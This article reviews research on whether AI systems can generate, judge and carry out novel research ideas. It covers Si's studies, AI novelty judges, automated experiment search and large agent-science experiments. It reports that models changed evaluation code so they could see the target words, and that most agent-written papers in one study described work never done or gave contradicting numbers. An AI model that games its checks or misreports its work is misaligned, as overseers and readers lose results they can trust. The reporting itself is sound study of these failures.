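Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas Claude wrote on each topic were distinct. Most ideas in the early batches were new, but later batches mostly repeated earlier ones, and the number of distinct ideas was levelling off by the end. Generating another 4,000 would probably have added few new ones.

Si gave The Cognitive Revolution two possible explanations for the repeated ideas. A narrow topic may contain only so many ideas, in which case people would run out too, or the model may be able to produce only a small number of distinct ones. He couldn't say which was right, partly because the team had not tried very hard to prevent repetition. It had only told Claude to avoid earlier titles, and had not retrained a model for variety or changed how it selects words. The study also couldn't show how soon people would start repeating themselves, since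 each expert wrote only one proposal.

Two hundred ideas is plenty if people have to carry them out. At the execution study's average of 103 hours per project, 200 projects would take more than 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Repetition among the ideas becomes a serious limit only when running an experiment takes nearly as little work as generating an idea.

Newer models may be less repetitive. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the background and research question from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, withheld the original hypotheses, and had the models propose their own. Hypotheses from non-reasoning models, the type Si used, were much alike, while those from reasoning models covered a wider range. Bao and colleagues did not ask one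 model for thousands of ideas on one topic, so their result doesn't show that Si's problem has gone away.

A comparison of the models' hypotheses with those of the scientists who wrote the papers was inconclusive about whether reasoning models or people proposed a wider range. But every model was less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, such as that a drug has no effect.

### Whether AI can pick the good ones

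The best AI judge in Si's study matched the reviewers 53.3% of the time. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz gave the figure as 56% and concluded that the AI was well behind human judges at conferences. But 56.1% is how often the study's own reviewers agreed with each other. On these proposals, the AI predicted the reviewers' judgments almost as well as other reviewers did, and both were close to chance. Because the reviewers' scores were so inconsistent, the AI's low score is weak evidence of whether it could recognise a good idea.

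AI judges have also done poorly against a more consistent standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements and score the proposals again. It kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident, and estimates that human researchers would agree with 77% of the preferences. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with 60%. Keeping only the clear cases raises the human figure, but it should also have made the task easier for the model.

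Novelty is particularly hard for AI to judge. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six Claude and GPT models could pick the more novel of two ideas. Dan Weld, a co-author, had criticised Si's study for relying on a single model. One idea in each pair came from an ICLR 2026 paper that scored in the top tenth of its area and whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The other either came from a paper in the bottom tenth whose originality reviewers had disputed or was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one attempt.

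The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. One prompt, inspired by Si's study, told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When Sternlicht and colleagues deleted the sentence about reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on pairs with an AI idea fell by 52.6 percentage points, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of those pairs. The same edit changed its accuracy on pairs of human papers by only about 7 points, so a lab that tested its judge only on published papers would have missed the problem.

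Letting AI judges look up related papers helped little. One judge correctly called an idea novel, but after reading papers that presented its two ingredients separately, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of the two. When judges compared two AI idea generators, changing the wording of the prompt also reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. This is a problem for developers who use an AI judge to show that a new system has more novel ideas than an old one.

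Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the AI ideas were less novel than the top ICLR papers. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing the sources and chose the human idea every time. This does not contradict Si's result, because these AI ideas came from a single prompt with no search or selection, and the human ideas were far above the average PhD student's. The finding about wording would hold even if the assumption were wrong, because opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

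Training an AI judge on experts' ratings seems to help. Bao and colleagues sent scientists AI hypotheses based on their own papers, and 6,749 of them returned 25,139 sets of ratings. The scientists did not rate any human hypotheses for comparison. No off-the-shelf AI judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, partly because the judges rated nearly everything fairly highly. Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the ratings, and it did better, identifying the hypothesis that a scientist found more novel in 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science. However, scientists thought hypotheses similar to their own were more likely to be true, and a model trained on their ratings could learn that preference.

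*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) cites Si's study as evidence that AI judgments of novelty fail to match human ones. It describes a method for improving these judgments without new ratings from experts. The method reads a model's estimate of an idea's novelty from its internal activity and feeds that estimate into the final answer, which improved performance by an average of 22% over other methods.

Matching experts may be the wrong aim, since reviewers' scores in the execution study barely predicted how projects would turn out. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) instead trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two methods would do better on benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 pairs of published methods with known results and tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included a newer method. Using a program that searched for related papers,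 it picked the better method 77% of the time, while models without this training did no better than chance.

On 45 NLP pairs, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time and the majority vote of five experts 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. The system was right 63.6% of the time on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for Si's project. Thirty-five ideas are too few for a precise estimate, but even a modest ability to predict results would help a lab decide what to try first.

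### Letting experiments choose

In the 2024 interview, Si said that an agent that could carry out ideas would make research more like coding, because the lab could try every idea and keep those that worked. His team's first attempts with such an agent had gone badly. On a text classification problem, the agent compared the new method with simple keyword matching, which no researcher would now accept as a serious baseline. It also sometimes skipped steps of the method it was meant to test.

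By January 2026, automated research worked on some problems. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model proposes ideas, the same model or another writes the code, and a GPU cluster runs the experiments. They tried it on two problems, each scored by a single number: improving a small model's accuracy at mathematics through further training, and training a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

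The system proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round. After the first round, half the ideas combined earlier ones that had beaten the starting method, and the other half were meant to be completely new. Later rounds gradually shifted towards combining successful ideas.

| Problem | Starting method | AI search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
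| Training time (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The best human result in mathematics came from a Stanford class that was assigned the same problem, while the training-time record came from a public contest. The AI therefore matched a strong student on the mathematics problem but was far behind specialists on training time. Its mathematics result also came in large part from careful tuning of settings, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler training method worked better than the standard one.

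This work again ran short of different ideas. Of the three models that ran the search, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas over the rounds, while the other two soon stopped improving. Si and colleagues then trained a model to propose ideas by rewarding it when its experiments did well. The training improved its average idea but not its best one, which matters more to a lab hoping for a breakthrough. The best idea did not improve because the model settled on a few simple changes that were easy to implement.

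Automatic scores also need protection from cheating. Early in development, models several times changed the code so that the language model could see the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to rewrite the test to prevent this.

Results from earlier experiments can make the search more efficient. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave models records from past experiments and asked them to predict which new changes would work. With a fixed budget for trying ideas, records from the same kind of problem increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and records from other problems by 11.6%.

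Si and colleagues now say their two earlier studies together show that AI ideas "often look convincing but are ineffective" once researchers carry them out. They still consider ideas the bottleneck in automated research, but they describe a shortage of ideas that work, whereas the 2024 result was about ideas that seemed new.

### Whether the result carries over to other fields

The 2024 study covered only ideas for research on prompting. Studies in other fields have found some interest in AI ideas, but they don't show that AI ideas have the same advantage there.

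Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn built SciMuse, which combines a language model with a map of concepts from 58 million papers to suggest ideas to individual scientists. According to Frontier's *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026), a summary of their paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, more than 100 research group leaders rated over 4,400 of its ideas and called about a quarter interesting. The figure covers only AI ideas, so it doesn't show whether group leaders would find their colleagues' ideas interesting more or less often.

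Bao and colleagues found that scientists rated AI ideas in social science lower than those in biology, medicine or chemistry on novelty, feasibility and the chance of being true. Across all fields, the chance of being true had more than twice as much influence as novelty on whether a scientist wanted to adopt an idea. This makes Si's result less useful for predicting what scientists will do with AI ideas, because novelty was the only measure on which AI ideas scored higher than human ideas in all of his statistical tests.

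Good ideas may not be the main thing automated research lacks, either. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers following them up. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The study had no human papers for comparison, but the agents failed even though people had chosen the research directions.

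A much larger experiment, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, let agents make more of their own choices. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 35 laboratories set research topics and budgets, and 936 agents then wrote papers and reviewed each other's work for twelve weeks. Most of the agents' experiments were on small language models, so this was AI research, but it covered a wider range of questions than Si's study.

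In one of the experiment's two comparisons with human work, two of Google's Gemini models scored 202 agent papers and matched human preprints without seeing who had written them. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher on novelty, which was marked out of 10, while the agents' papers scored about 2 points higher on experimental rigour. Sternlicht and colleagues' results suggest that the small novelty gap might change with the wording of the prompt, which is a reason to give it little weight.

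The other comparison covered continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Only 20% of the 125 agent studies introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or an observed phenomenon, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. The true gap is probably smaller, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences and the agent studies had not been screened in this way.

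Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans' but introduced far fewer new concepts. Maier adds that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, and that papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. The lower novelty is the opposite of Si's 2024 result, but it fits the execution study, in which AI ideas lost their novelty lead after researchers carried them out.

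### An old model and current systems

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a survey published in September 2026, describes both the 2024 study and the execution study. It reports that the AI ideas were less feasible and that finished human projects scored higher, although neither difference was significant in every test. It lists both among tests that researchers ran only once, on models from 2024 and 2025, and found no later results for either.

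Si's agent used a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he had chosen over GPT-4 after looking at ideas from both. The agent could not run experiments to test its ideas. Si was already planning to try o1 when he gave the interview. A newer model might have better ideas, which would make the execution study too pessimistic about current AI. Its ideas might also no longer be more novel than the human ones, for instance if developers had trained it to propose safer ideas that are more likely to work.

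AI systems now do much more of the research work besides coming up with ideas. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't show how often Claude came up with the idea behind the work. But an agent that can test its own ideas depends less on how reviewers judge its proposals.

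Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI is pulling further ahead on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Si's mathematics and training-time problems are checkable, since a computer can score each attempt. Results on open-ended research have been much worse. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers who had written two human papers reviewed agent-written papers and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers said that the experiments were badly motivated and that the papers contributed nothing new.

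Deciding which question is worth studying remains an open-ended task, and the 2024 scores don't measure how well a current model would do it. Measuring that would require repeating the study with new reviewers and a 2026 model. Payments to participants in the original study came to about $30,000, which is little compared with what AI companies spend on research.
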